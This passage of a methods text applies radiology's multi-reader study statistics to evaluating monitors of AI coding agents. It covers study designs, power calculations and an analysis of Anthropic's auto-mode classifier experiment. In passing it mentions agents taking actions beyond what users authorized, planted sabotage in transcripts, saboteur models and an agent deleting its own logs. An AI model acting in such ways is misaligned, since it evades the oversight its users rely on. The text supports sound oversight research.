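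Rates near 0 or 100% can make standard errors and intervals unreliable. If every reviewer catches every harmful case, all bootstrap samples give 100% and the standard error is zero. The Obuchowski–Rockette method can produce intervals that extend past 100%. A logistic mixed model keeps its estimates between 0 and 100%, but Song and colleagues warn that analysts often convert its intercept into a catch rate without averaging over readers and cases. With an intercept of 2 and random effects with a combined standard deviation of 2, this shortcut gives 88%, while the true average is about 78%. *MRMCbinary* (Lee and Lee, 2025) provides software for comparing two conditions, based on conditional logistic regression and McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs of decisions that differ.

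The analyst can compare a monitor with a panel at the threshold the developer will use by subtracting the monitor's catch rate from each reviewer's, as with AUCs, and doing the same for false-alarm rates. If the monitor has higher rates of both, these differences alone don't show which is better. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of harmful transcripts and flags 5% of harmless ones, the panel averages 80% and 2%, and one transcript in a thousand is harmful. In 100,000 transcripts, the monitor catches ten more harmful ones and raises about 3,000 more false alarms, or 300 for each extra catch. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* cites evidence that women would accept 500 false positives in breast screening for one additional cancer found. A developer willing to accept that many false alarms per extra catch would choose the monitor, while one who would accept only 100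 would keep the panel.

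## Who reads which cases: crossed, split and one-case-per-reader designs

The invented comparison of four reviewers with and without a monitor had a fully crossed design, in which every reader judges every case under every condition. This design takes a lot of reviewer time. Annotators in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion among AI agents, needed 10 to 40 minutes per transcript. At 25 minutes each, a reviewer would spend 33 hours reading 40 transcripts twice. Researchers can reduce the workload by dividing up the readers, the cases or both, but the division affects which errors cancel and how precise the result is.

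### Five designs for the same 320 readings

Hillis and Schartz describe five balanced designs, which differ in their covariances under the Obuchowski–Rockette model. Cov1 is the covariance between one reader's errors under two conditions, Cov2 between two readers' errors under the same condition, and Cov3 between two readers' errors under different conditions. If two AUCs come from separate sets of transcripts, their errors are independent, so the covariance is zero.

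Each design in the table has 320 readings, and each AUC is computed from 40 transcripts. The standard errors use the variances from the invented example. They also assume a standard deviation of 0.03 in the reviewers' general skill, which affects only the second row.

| Design | Reviewers | Transcripts | Covariances | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 4 | 40 | All three remain | 0.048 |
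| Readers nested in condition | 8 | 40 | No Cov1 | 0.061 |
| Cases nested in condition | 4 | 80 | Cov1 and Cov3 are zero | 0.091 |
| Cases nested in reader | 4 | 160 | Cov2 and Cov3 are zero | 0.029 |
| Mixed, with two blocks | 4 | 80 | All three remain within a block, none between blocks | 0.037 |

All rows except the second come from the earlier formula for the variance of the average gain, with the missing covariances set to zero. With blocks, the r − 1 that multiplies Cov2 − Cov3 becomes the number of readers per block minus one.

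The fully crossed design gets the most precision from a given set of readers and cases. It suits short cases, such as single commands, and scarce ones, such as the five models in the saboteur audit. It also suits automated monitors, because running them on every case takes little time or money.

When readers are nested in condition, each reader works under only one condition, but everyone reads the same cases. This design suits comparing security engineers with ordinary developers, or reviewers with and without special training. No reader has two AUCs, so Cov1 doesn't exist, and differences in general skill no longer cancel. With r readers per condition, the variance of the difference is (2/r) × [Var(R) + Var(T\*R) + Var(error) + (r − 1)Cov2] − 2Cov3. In Hillis and Schartz's example, this design needed about a quarter more readings than a crossed one for the same power. A study can use both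 designs. In *Clinical Performance of Contrast-Enhanced Mammography Versus Breast MRI*, the same four radiologists read ordinary and contrast-enhanced mammograms, while another four read MRI scans of the same patients.

When cases are nested in condition, each reader works under both conditions but sees different cases in each. Radiologists need this design if a patient can't safely have both tests, for example because of the radiation dose. Live agent sessions are similar, since each happens only once, under one kind of supervision. Because the two sets of cases are independent, chance differences in their difficulty don't cancel when the conditions are compared, and in the example the standard error nearly doubles.

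Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a loose version of this design. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the actions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, instead of the user. A model graded the harm in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups contained different sessions, and probably different users, because auto mode was still optional. People who turned it on may have given their agents safer or riskier work, and a larger sample would not remove that bias.

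When cases are nested in reader, each person reads their own set of cases under every condition. This design suits developers reviewing their own agents' sessions, since outsiders would often lack the context to judge them. It has the smallest standard error in the table because no two reviewers read the same transcripts, so chance differences between transcripts tend to average out across reviewers. The analysis is also simple. Each reviewer's gain reflects that reviewer's ability and a separate sample of transcripts, so the spread among the gains includes both sources of error and an ordinary paired t test is valid. However, the design needs 160 labelled transcripts instead of 40, and the data can't show whether a reviewer with a low AUC is less able or had harder transcripts.

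*Inter-Agent Influence* shows how much a few shared cases can help with that last problem. Its 247 annotators checked an automated scorer's verdicts on 300 transcripts, but only 53 transcripts had two annotators. Where a single annotator disagreed with the scorer, either could have been wrong. The 53 shared transcripts showed that annotators were inconsistent. On questions about which mechanisms of influence were present, two annotators agreed with each other 68% of the time (a kappa of only 0.27), less often than either agreed with the scorer.

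The mixed design divides both readers and cases into blocks. Each reader reads all the cases in their own block, and no others, under every condition. It is a compromise between the crossed design, which has one block, and the design with cases nested in reader, which has one reader per block.

### Why long transcripts favour blocks

A tenth reading of the same transcript adds less information than a first reading of a new one, because readers tend to find the same cases hard. Gallas says this is why block designs, which radiologists usually call split-plot designs, are efficient. *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs* (Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, 2012) compared designs for two imaging tests. Efficiency here is the variance of the two-block design divided by each design's variance, so higher is better.

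| Design | Readers | Patients | Total readings | Readings per reader | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed, fewer patients | 6 | 60 | 720 | 120 | 0.83 |
| Two blocks | 6 | 120 | 720 | 120 | 1.00 |
| Three blocks | 9 | 120 | 720 | 80 | 1.20 |
| Four blocks | 12 | 120 | 720 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Fully crossed, all patients | 6 | 120 | 1,440 | 240 | 1.16 |
| Readers nested in condition | 12 | 120 | 1,440 | 120 | 0.90 |

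The four-block design gave more precise estimates than a crossed study with twice as many readings, and each reader read only a quarter as many cases. But it needed twice as many readers, which is a drawback if few people are qualified.

In one sub-study of VIPER, a large mammography study, 20 radiologists divided into groups made 3,080 readings of 308 cancer-free cases. The standard error of their average specificity was 0.040. Having all 20 read every case would have taken 6,160 readings and, according to a model, reduced the standard error only to 0.039.

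The extra cases all need reference labels. *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies* (Chen, Gong and Gallas, 2018) proves that dividing readers and cases into blocks can match the power of a crossed design with fewer readings, and describes the choice as a trade-off between collecting more readings and verifying more cases. Blocks suit studies where researchers plant sabotage in agent transcripts, because planting it supplies most of the label, while a careful human reading takes half an hour. Audits of whole models favour a crossed design, since building another saboteur is much harder than asking another auditor to examine an existing one.

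Blocks also help less when Cov2 and Cov3 are nearly equal, because errors common to the panel then cancel out of the comparison anyway. In the breast-imaging data that Obuchowski and colleagues analyzed, where radiologists read with and without computer assistance, Cov2 and Cov3 differed by less than 1% of the error variance. For the same number of readings, a crossed design would have been about as precise as one with blocks and needed fewer patients.

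The benefit is much larger when a panel is compared with a single monitor. In Chakraborty's comparison of nine radiologists with one program, nearly all the error in the estimated difference came from the choice of mammograms. Suppose the radiologists had worked in three blocks of three, with each block reading its own 200 mammograms, while the program read all 600. The standard error of the difference would have fallen from 0.032 to 0.020 with the same 1,800 human readings.

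Researchers assign readers and cases to blocks at random and give each block the same mix of harmful and benign cases. Gallas's rules of thumb are at least 20 cases of each kind per reader, to estimate how well that reader performs, and at least three readers per case, to estimate how readers differ. A study of 160 transcripts could therefore use 12 reviewers in four blocks of three, with 40 transcripts per block. At 25 minutes per transcript, each reviewer would read for 33 hours over the two conditions, compared with 133 hours in a crossed design.

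The analysis changes little. In the Obuchowski–Rockette test, the analyst measures how much readers' gains vary within each block, and multiplies Cov2 − Cov3 by the number of readers in a block instead of the number in the study. Obuchowski and colleagues tested this version in simulations alongside two others, including one based on U-statistics. All three had false-positive rates slightly below the intended 5% and almost identical power.

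A blocked design can also compare several monitors at once. One layout in the same paper has four blocks of nine readers, four blocks of 50 patients and four computer aids. Every reader sees every patient both unaided and with one aid, and the aid changes from one block of patients to the next. Each aid is therefore used by every block of readers and on every block of patients. Each reader makes 400 readings, instead of the 1,000 needed to read all 200 patients unaided and with each of the four aids.

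### One dangerous command per person

Anthropic's main evidence for auto mode came from an experiment, published in August 2026, that divided cases among reviewers in an extreme way. Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks its user to approve commands before it runs them. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

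The testers blocked 143 of these 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and the tester alone blocked 6. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110, which completes the two-by-two table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
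| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Showing each tester only one dangerous command makes sense, because a tester who has just seen one will probably check the next prompt more carefully. But one response isn't enough to estimate a tester's individual catch rate. A tester who approved the command may have been careless, or the command may have been one that most people would approve.

The gap is (800 − 6)/1,053, or 75 percentage points. Its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n for n independent pairs, of which b differ in one direction and c in the other. That gives 1.4 points, and a 95% interval from 73 to 78 points. But the pairs are independent only if the commands are, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used.

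Suppose there were 10 commands, each shown to about 105 testers, and results for the same command had a correlation of 0.2. The design effect would be 1 + 0.2 × 104.3, or about 22, so the 1,053 results would carry as much information as 48 independent ones. The standard error would rise to 6.4 points, and the confidence interval, adjusted for having only ten commands, would run from about 61 to 90 points. Adding another thousand testers would raise the effective sample size only from 48 to 49, because with ten commands and this correlation it cannot exceed 10/0.2 = 50.

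If 351 commands had each been shown to three testers, the same correlation would have given a design effect of 1.4 and an effective sample of about 750. The experimenters would have had to write many more dangerous commands, but would not have needed more people.

The classifier's catch rate could be even less certain than the human one. If it gave the same verdict on a command in every session, the correlation would be 1 and its 89% would be equivalent to catching about nine commands out of ten, which has an exact 95% interval of 55% to nearly 100%. For the testers, an effective sample of 48 gives a Wilson interval of about 7% to 26%. Even in this pessimistic case, the two intervals are far apart. Repeated commands are therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, although they could easily make the published percentages wrong for other dangerous commands.

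The same limit applies to other studies that add ratings to a small set of cases. The human baseline in one 2025 benchmark pooled three ratings of each of 32 transcripts. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUC near 0.72 on 12 benign and 20 harmful cases has a standard error of about 0.09, so its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

### No false-alarm rate for either side

All 1,053 commands in the comparison were dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The experiment doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier. The sessions also contained harmless prompts, which Anthropic could perhaps use to calculate both rates. A stricter test would instead use harmless commands that look unusual, because ordinary prompts are easy to approve correctly.

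Separate data make it unlikely that the classifier did better by blocking nearly everything. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the classifier, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts, presumably with good reason in some cases. Because these rates come from different people and different actions, we can't use them to tell whether the classifier or the users raise fewer false alarms.

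The earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized (Wilson interval roughly 9% to 30%). No comparable human rate exists, and these 52 actions can't be used to estimate one fairly. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so people had by definition caught some of them. Anthropic concedes in the same article that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully, which the testers in the later experiment evidently didn't do.

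### Fatigue, rarity and the laboratory

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, and it would also fit what developers report about their own work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely.

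However, each tester made only one of the decisions that counted, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the experimenters chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If they did, the two groups should be similar. Otherwise, people who approve everything quickly may have reached more prompts and been overrepresented in the late group.

That could lower the blocking rate even if nobody's attention changed. Suppose careful testers always block 20% of dangerous commands and hasty ones always block 4%. The overall rate would fall from 17% to 5% if careful testers made up 81% of the early group and 6% of the late one. Such a large shift seems unlikely, so fatigue or habit probably explains at least part of the fall.

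Rarity may also explain part of it. After 50 harmless prompts, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested the effect of rarity on radiologists by slipping 100 mammograms into their normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer. Each of these mammograms went to one of 14 radiologists. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. But the setting also changed, from clinic to laboratory, so the comparison can't separate its effect from that of rarity.

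VIPER separated these better by varying the share of cancers, from 11% to 50%, within laboratory studies. As cancer became more common, the radiologists flagged more images both with and without cancer, but their ROC curves hardly changed. Rarity seems to have affected their threshold more than their ability to tell the two apart. If reviewers of agent actions behave similarly, a panel's AUC on a test set that is half harmful may be a fair guide to its ability, but its catch rate on that set will overstate its catch rate in deployment. VIPER doesn't cover anything as rare as one dangerous command among dozens of prompts, where people may stop reading altogether.

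Laboratory behaviour can differ from normal work in other ways. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur, Bandos and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists rate mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their performance had varied less there. Anthropic's testers, too, had less at stake than a developer whose own files are at risk, which might have made them careless, though knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The 13.6% could therefore be too low or too high for developers at work.

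### Randomized order, balanced blocks and washout

Randomizing the order of cases separately for each reader spreads the effect of fatigue over all the cases, so the same transcripts don't always come last, when people are tired. It also lets researchers measure fatigue by comparing early and late readings. In an experiment like Anthropic's, they would assign the position of the dangerous command at random before the session starts, and count the testers who stop before reaching it.

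The order of the conditions also matters. In the invented study, all four reviewers read the transcripts unaided first and with the monitor some months later. If practice alone raised their AUCs by 0.03, only 0.05 of the 0.08 gain would be due to the monitor. A crossover design avoids this bias by splitting the transcripts into two balanced sets. In the first session, reviewers read set A unaided and set B with the monitor, and in the second they swap. Practice then helps both conditions equally, so it cancels out of the average gain. VIPER used this design to compare film with digital mammograms.

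Between sessions, reviewers need a washout period, a gap long enough for them to forget the cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* gives at least a month as common practice, and VIPER's gaps lasted at least 27 days, with a median of 50. Agent transcripts may need longer, because a transcript of an agent deleting its own logs is probably easier to remember than one mammogram among hundreds. If reviewers can't forget the cases, the researchers can nest readers in condition and accept the loss of precision. An LLM monitor that starts each transcript with an empty context needs no washout. If it scores many transcripts in one conversation, earlier ones can influence later scores, so the researchers should randomize the order, as they would for people.

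The rarity of harmful cases is harder to reproduce. To show a reviewer 20 harmful cases at a rate of 1%, researchers need 2,000 cases. That may be practical for commands that take a few seconds each, but at 25 minutes per transcript, the review would take more than 800 hours.

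## How many readers and cases a study needs

The invented study of four reviewers and 40 transcripts found a gain of 0.08 with the monitor's help, but the p-value was 0.10. The study was probably too small. If the true gain was 0.08 and the variance estimates were right, a study of that size would reach significance only 38% of the time. With the same four reviewers and 120 transcripts, it would do so 80% of the time, which is the usual target for power.

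Before collecting data, researchers can calculate how many readers and cases a study needs. They decide what difference they want to detect, estimate the variance components, and work out the power for various numbers of readers and cases.

### Choosing the difference to detect

Hillis and Schartz advise starting with the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If a monitor is meant to help reviewers, that could be the smallest gain in AUC that would justify paying for it. If the study then needs more readers or cases than the researchers can get, they can look for more resources, aim to detect a larger difference or accept lower power.

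A study designed to detect a larger difference may miss a smaller one. With the variances of the aorta study, a five-reader study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 has only 39% power if the true difference is 0.03. A non-significant result would then be largely inconclusive, because the confidence interval would probably include both zero and differences that matter.

Hillis and Schartz would plan a study around the difference observed in a pilot only when nobody can say what size of difference matters. Chakraborty's textbook chapter *Sample size estimation* considers both the observed difference and a "best case" that adds two standard errors to it. For the aorta study, these are 0.044 and 0.088. A study with five readers would need only about 50 cases to detect a difference of 0.088, but its power would be about 29% if the true difference were 0.044.

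### Calculating the power

When two conditions truly differ, the F statistic follows a *noncentral* F distribution, which tends to produce larger values than the ordinary one. How much larger depends on the noncentrality parameter, λ. This is the square of the true difference, d, divided by the variance of the observed average difference. For a fully crossed study with r readers and c cases, planned from a pilot with c₀ cases, Hillis and Schartz give

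λ = (r d²/2) / D

D = Var(T\*R) + (c₀/c) × [Var(error) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

- The numerator grows with the number of readers and with the square of the difference, so halving the difference divides λ by four.
- Var(T\*R) comes from true differences in how much readers gain. Those differences would remain even if every reader judged a million cases, so this term doesn't shrink as c grows.
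- Var(error) − Cov1 is the error that remains when we compare one reader's two AUCs.
- (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3) is the error common to the whole panel, which more readers can't average out.
- The factor c₀/c shrinks the error terms because they come from sampling cases and from readers' inconsistency on individual cases. Both average out over a larger set, so doubling the number of cases halves these terms.

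Var(R) is missing because readers' general skill cancels out of the comparison.

The degrees of freedom follow from the formula for the F test, with expected values in place of estimates:

df = (r − 1) × {D / (Var(T\*R) + (c₀/c) × [Var(error) − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3)])}²

The power is the probability that a noncentral F variable with 1 and df degrees of freedom and noncentrality parameter λ exceeds the test's critical value. In R, this is `1 - pf(qf(0.95, 1, df), 1, df, ncp = lambda)`. When df is large, 80% power requires a λ of 7.85, so the true difference must be 2.8 times its standard error. A smaller df requires a larger λ.

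### Planning from the aorta study

Hillis and Schartz use the aorta study of five radiologists and 114 patients as a pilot for a larger study. The pilot gave estimates of 0.000200 for Var(T\*R), 0.000802 for Var(error), 0.000347 for Cov1 and 0.000105 for Cov2 − Cov3. They want the larger study to have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05.

With five readers and 213 cases, the terms in square brackets add up to 0.000876. Multiplying by 114/213 gives 0.000469, and adding Var(T\*R) gives a D of 0.000669. The numerator is 5 × 0.05²/2 = 0.00625, so λ is 9.3. The degrees of freedom come to 11.9, and the power is 80%.

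With six readers, 170 cases are enough. With three, the paper's program found no sufficient number of cases up to 2,000, and none exists beyond that. As the number of cases grows without limit, D approaches Var(T\*R), the degrees of freedom fall to 2, and the power approaches only 62%. Five readers would also be too few to detect a smaller difference of 0.025, since their power would approach only 56%.

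The requirement also depends on what the analysis treats as a sample.

| Treated as a sample | Cases needed with five readers | Power with seven readers and 148 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 213 | 0.802 |
| Cases only | 126 | 0.899 |
| Readers only | 166 | 0.945 |

With five readers, a study needs fewer cases if it treats the readers as fixed than if it treats the cases as fixed, but with seven readers, treating the cases as fixed gives more power. This is because a test based only on the spread among five readers has four degrees of freedom, so only a large difference reaches significance. The number of cases still matters when the cases are fixed, because each reader's inconsistency averages out over more cases.

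Researchers can also use estimates from a crossed pilot to plan other designs. When readers are nested in condition, Hillis and Schartz find that ten readers per condition need 135 cases, or 2,700 readings by 20 people. Eight readers in a crossed study reach the same power with 134 cases and 2,144 readings. When cases are nested in reader, Cov2 and Cov3 are zero and df is r − 1. Eight readers would then need about 71 cases each, or 1,136 readings in total, but the researchers would have to label 568 cases instead of 134.

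### Planning without a pilot

Few studies of AI oversight publish variance components, so researchers may have to guess them. Hillis and Schartz show how to do this with an example in which the investigator expects an average AUC of at least 0.85 and wants to detect a difference of 0.06, using equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients.

She guesses Var(T\*R) from how much she expects readers' true gains to differ. If the middle 95% of true gains span a range w, Var(T\*R) is (w/3.92)²/2. She expects w to be at most 0.06, which gives a variance of at most 0.00012, rounded to 0.0001 in the example.

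To estimate the covariances, she guesses correlations, because they change less than covariances when the number of cases changes. In the 20 radiology comparisons that Hillis and Schartz cite, the correlation between one reader's errors under two conditions ranged from 0.35 to 0.59. She uses 0.35 because a lower value gives a larger and therefore safer sample size. She sets the difference between the other two correlations, (Cov2 − Cov3)/Var(error), to 0.05 because the two tests are similar.

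Var(error) comes from a formula by Obuchowski:

Var(error) = 0.0099 × e^(−a²/2) × [(5a² + 8) + (a² + 8)/R] / n

Here n is the number of harmful cases (diseased patients, in radiology), R is the number of benign cases per harmful case, and a is √2 times the inverse normal of the AUC. The inverse normal of 0.85 is the point below which 85% of a standard normal distribution lies, which is 1.036, so a is 1.466. With 100 cases of each kind, the formula gives

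0.0099 × 0.3416 × 28.89 / 100 = 0.000977

This corresponds to 200 cases in total, so c₀ is 200. For six readers and 172 cases:

D = 0.0001 + (200/172) × 0.000977 × [1 − 0.35 + 5 × 0.05] = 0.00112

The numerator is 6 × 0.06²/2 = 0.0108, so λ is 9.6. With 10.3 degrees of freedom, this gives 80% power. Using the unrounded value, 0.00012, would add only about four cases.

Obuchowski's formula tends to overestimate error variance. For the aorta study it gives 0.00109, 36% above the estimate from the data. For an AUC of 0.85 with 100 cases of each kind, it gives 0.00098, while Hanley and McNeil's formula gives 0.00076.

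Researchers can use the same formula to plan a study of a single monitor with no comparison. To estimate an AUC of about 0.85 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, they need 1.96² × 0.0977/0.05², or about 150 harmful cases and as many benign ones. *Italian Version of the Cornell Assessment of Pediatric Delirium* used this calculation for an AUC of 0.80 and a margin of 0.08, and planned for 70 patients in all, though the formula seems to give that number for each group.

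The default values in sample-size software are worth checking. Robert recommends at least five readers in *Sample Size Estimations for Planning Multi-Reader Multi-Case (MRMC) Studies Without Pilot Data*, an R package that sets both between-reader correlations to 0.3 by default, which makes Cov2 − Cov3 zero. In Hillis and Schartz's example with six readers, a value of zero would reduce the requirement only from 172 cases to about 164, because the test would also lose degrees of freedom. With ten readers, the requirement would fall from about 106 cases to 74. The true value could be well above zero with an LLM monitor, and a large study planned with the default would then be too small.

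### How far to trust a pilot

A pilot's variance estimates can be badly wrong, especially Var(T\*R), which depends on the spread of gains among a handful of readers. In the aorta study, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for Var(T\*R) runs from zero to about 0.004, 20 times the estimate. To detect a difference of 0.05, a study with five readers would need about 136 cases if the true value were zero, but almost 800 if it were only twice the estimate.

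Chakraborty (2010), in *Prediction Accuracy of a Sample-size Estimation Method for ROC Studies*, tested how often a pilot study accurately predicts the number of cases needed. He simulated thousands of pilot studies, each with five readers and 100 cases, and used each one to predict how many cases ten readers would need for 80% power to detect a difference of 0.06. Because the data were simulated, he could calculate the true power of each plan. He counted a prediction as accurate if the true power was between 75% and 90%.

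| | Readers vary little, cases vary a lot | Readers vary a lot, cases vary little |
|---|---|---|
| Cases truly needed | 162 | 190 |
| Median prediction | 225 | 159 |
| Predictions that hit the limit of 2,000 cases | 13% | 39% |
| Accurate predictions, five pilot readers | 38% | 26% |
| Accurate predictions, 30 pilot readers | 51% | 46% |

Most five-reader pilots led to a study that was clearly too small or larger than necessary. Even with 30 pilot readers, more than most full studies have, only about half of the predictions were accurate. Predictions for studies with fixed readers don't use Var(T\*R), so they were more accurate: about 50% were accurate with a five-reader pilot.

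Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum (2011), in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, found in their simulations that the average power estimate was close to the true power. Even so, individual estimates may miss widely, because errors in both directions can average out. They also advise choosing pilot readers and cases that resemble those of the planned study. A pilot on short, obvious transcripts gives little information about the variance on long, subtle ones.

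It is therefore sensible to calculate the sample size for several values of Var(T\*R). If the required size varies greatly, adding readers is usually safer than adding cases, because more readers reduce the effect of Var(T\*R) whatever its value.

### Unequal numbers of harmful and benign cases

Harmful cases are usually harder to obtain than benign ones, so researchers may want to compensate by adding benign cases. Obuchowski's formula shows how much this helps when the AUC is 0.85.

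| Harmful cases | Benign cases | Var(error) | Standard error of one AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.00195 | 0.044 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.00150 | 0.039 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.00130 | 0.036 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |

With 50 harmful cases, going from 50 to 150 benign cases reduces the error in the AUC estimate, but adding another 850 hardly helps because most of the remaining error comes from the harmful cases. Adding 50 harmful cases reduces the error more than adding hundreds of benign ones, though the exact balance depends on how the scores are distributed. Estimating a catch rate at a low false-alarm rate, however, can require thousands of benign cases.

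The factor c₀/c applies only when the new study has the same mix of cases as the pilot. The aorta study had 45 diseased patients and 69 healthy ones, so a new study of 213 cases would need 84 diseased patients and 129 healthy ones. For a different mix, Hillis and colleagues adjust the pilot estimates by resampling the pilot cases. Gallas's U-statistic method can adjust for the mix more directly, because it estimates the contributions of harmful and benign cases separately.

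### One monitor against a panel

A comparison of one monitor with a panel uses the differences between each reviewer's AUC and the monitor's. If Var and Cov2 describe the errors in these differences, and the pilot had c₀ cases, then

λ = r d² / {Var(readers) + (c₀/c) × [Var + (r − 1)Cov2]}

Var(readers) is the variance of the reviewers' true AUCs. Differences in general skill matter here because the same monitor AUC is subtracted from each reviewer's AUC, which leaves those differences in place. They would cancel out if the study compared the same reviewers under two conditions.

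*Standalone CAD* reports a Var of 0.0014 and a Cov2 of 0.000924 for nine radiologists and one program reading 200 mammograms. Var(readers), which doesn't shrink with more cases, was about 0.0004.

A study with nine readers and 3,000 cases has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.03, with a λ of 8.2 on about 42 degrees of freedom. The table gives the approximate number of cases needed for other panels and differences, assuming that 40% of cases are diseased, as in the original mix.

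| Difference in AUC | 5 readers | 9 readers | 20 readers | Unlimited readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 170 | 160 | 150 | 145 |
| 0.05 | 920 | 720 | 640 | 580 |
| 0.03 | Not possible | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

Even with an unlimited number of readers, a study needs 1,600 cases to detect a difference of 0.03, mainly because of the error in the monitor's AUC. With five readers, adding cases cannot raise the power to detect that difference above 71%. These components come from radiology and probably differ for agent transcripts. If the same transcripts were hard for the monitor and for people, Cov2 would be smaller and a smaller study would suffice. But a study with 100 transcripts is unlikely to detect a difference of 0.05 unless the components are far more favourable than these.

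Giving each reader a separate set of cases takes much less human time than a crossed design, in which every reader reviews every case. For a gap of 0.05, nine readers would need about 157 cases each, or roughly 1,400 cases and 1,400 human readings in total. The crossed design needs only 720 cases but 6,480 human readings.

*Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether a neural network performed similarly to people. In each trial, a person saw two brain images, one containing a line and the other a pair of dots, and chose the one with the dots. The share of correct choices estimates the AUC. The researchers calculated from a pilot with three readers and 50 pairs that they needed four readers with 160 pairs each. They set a similarity margin of 0.1, which they called relatively relaxed.

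Every reader judged images from two reconstruction methods at two scanning speeds, and all four 95% intervals for the difference between the network and people lay within the margin. In one of the four comparisons, the network chose correctly 95% of the time and people 89%, with an interval from 0.034 to 0.095. The two counted as similar even though the network made about half as many errors. The sample was large enough to test for similarity, but the margin was so wide that similarity was easy to show.

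Comparing two fixed monitors is simpler, because only the cases are a sample. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases are needed when the weaker test has an AUC of 0.80, in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. Detecting a difference of 0.02 with continuous scores required 909 cases of each kind if the tests' scores had a correlation of 0.8, and about three times as many if the correlation was 0.3. Detecting a difference of 0.10 required as few as 36 of each kind. Coarse ratings required more cases than continuous scores, but part of that gap may come from using different formulas for the two, Obuchowski's and Hanley and McNeil's.

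### Planning for non-inferiority

A study that aims to show non-inferiority can use the same formulas. Hillis and Schartz replace d with the expected advantage of the new condition plus the margin. Suppose researchers expect the new condition to be better by 0.02 and will tolerate a loss of less than 0.03. Then d is 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05, and with a one-sided test at 2.5%, a study with five readers again needs 213 cases, based on the aorta data.

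The result depends heavily on the expected advantage. Consider nine reviewers, one monitor, the radiology components above and a margin of 0.05.

| Monitor's true advantage | Effective difference | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 340 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 720 |
| −0.02 | 0.03 | 3,000 |

Approving a monitor that is slightly worse than human reviewers, but still within the allowed margin, takes a very large study. Researchers who assume their monitor is slightly better can plan a much smaller study, but if they are wrong, the study will probably be inconclusive.

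Showing equivalence requires more cases, because the confidence interval has to stay within both limits. If the monitor and the panel are exactly equal, the margin must be 3.24 standard errors instead of 2.80. When most of the error comes from the choice of cases, the study needs about a third more cases.

### Simulating the study

The formulas don't cover every design. Blocks may differ in size, reviewers may drop out, or AUCs may be so close to 1 that the normal approximation fails. Researchers can then estimate the power by simulation:

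1. Write a program that generates scores for every reader, case and condition, with a chosen true difference between conditions.
2. Remove the readings that the design leaves out.
3. Run the planned analysis and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat this at least a thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Set the true difference to zero and repeat. The share of significant results should now be about 5%.

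With a thousand repeats, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

Most radiology researchers use a model by Roe and Metz for the first step, according to *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*. The model builds each score from an average for harmful or benign cases, an effect of the condition, and random effects for the reader, the case and their interactions. In Chakraborty's simulations, the variances of the random noise and all terms involving cases added up to 1. The variance of readers' general tendencies was only 0.0055 in one setting and 0.03 in the other. Researchers can adjust these values until the simulated AUCs vary about as much as those in their pilot.

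Simulation is also a useful check when a formula exists. Fred Hutch's *Sample Size/Power Calculations*, a page on studies of medical biomarkers, says that its formulas won't give exactly the right power and recommends simulating afterwards and adjusting the sample size. Researchers with a pilot set of scored cases can resample those cases instead of modelling the scores. The online tool powerROC compares two prediction models this way, drawing new test sets from the pilot cases with replacement and testing the difference between the models in each set. This suits a comparison of two fixed monitors, but for a panel of reviewers the program would have to resample the reviewers as well, which is unreliable with only three or four.

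### The cost in reviewer hours

The study with the fewest readings does not always take the least time. The table shows crossed designs that all have 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 between two conditions, given the variances of the aorta study. Each reading takes 25 minutes. The last column adds an invented figure of three hours per case for building and labelling.

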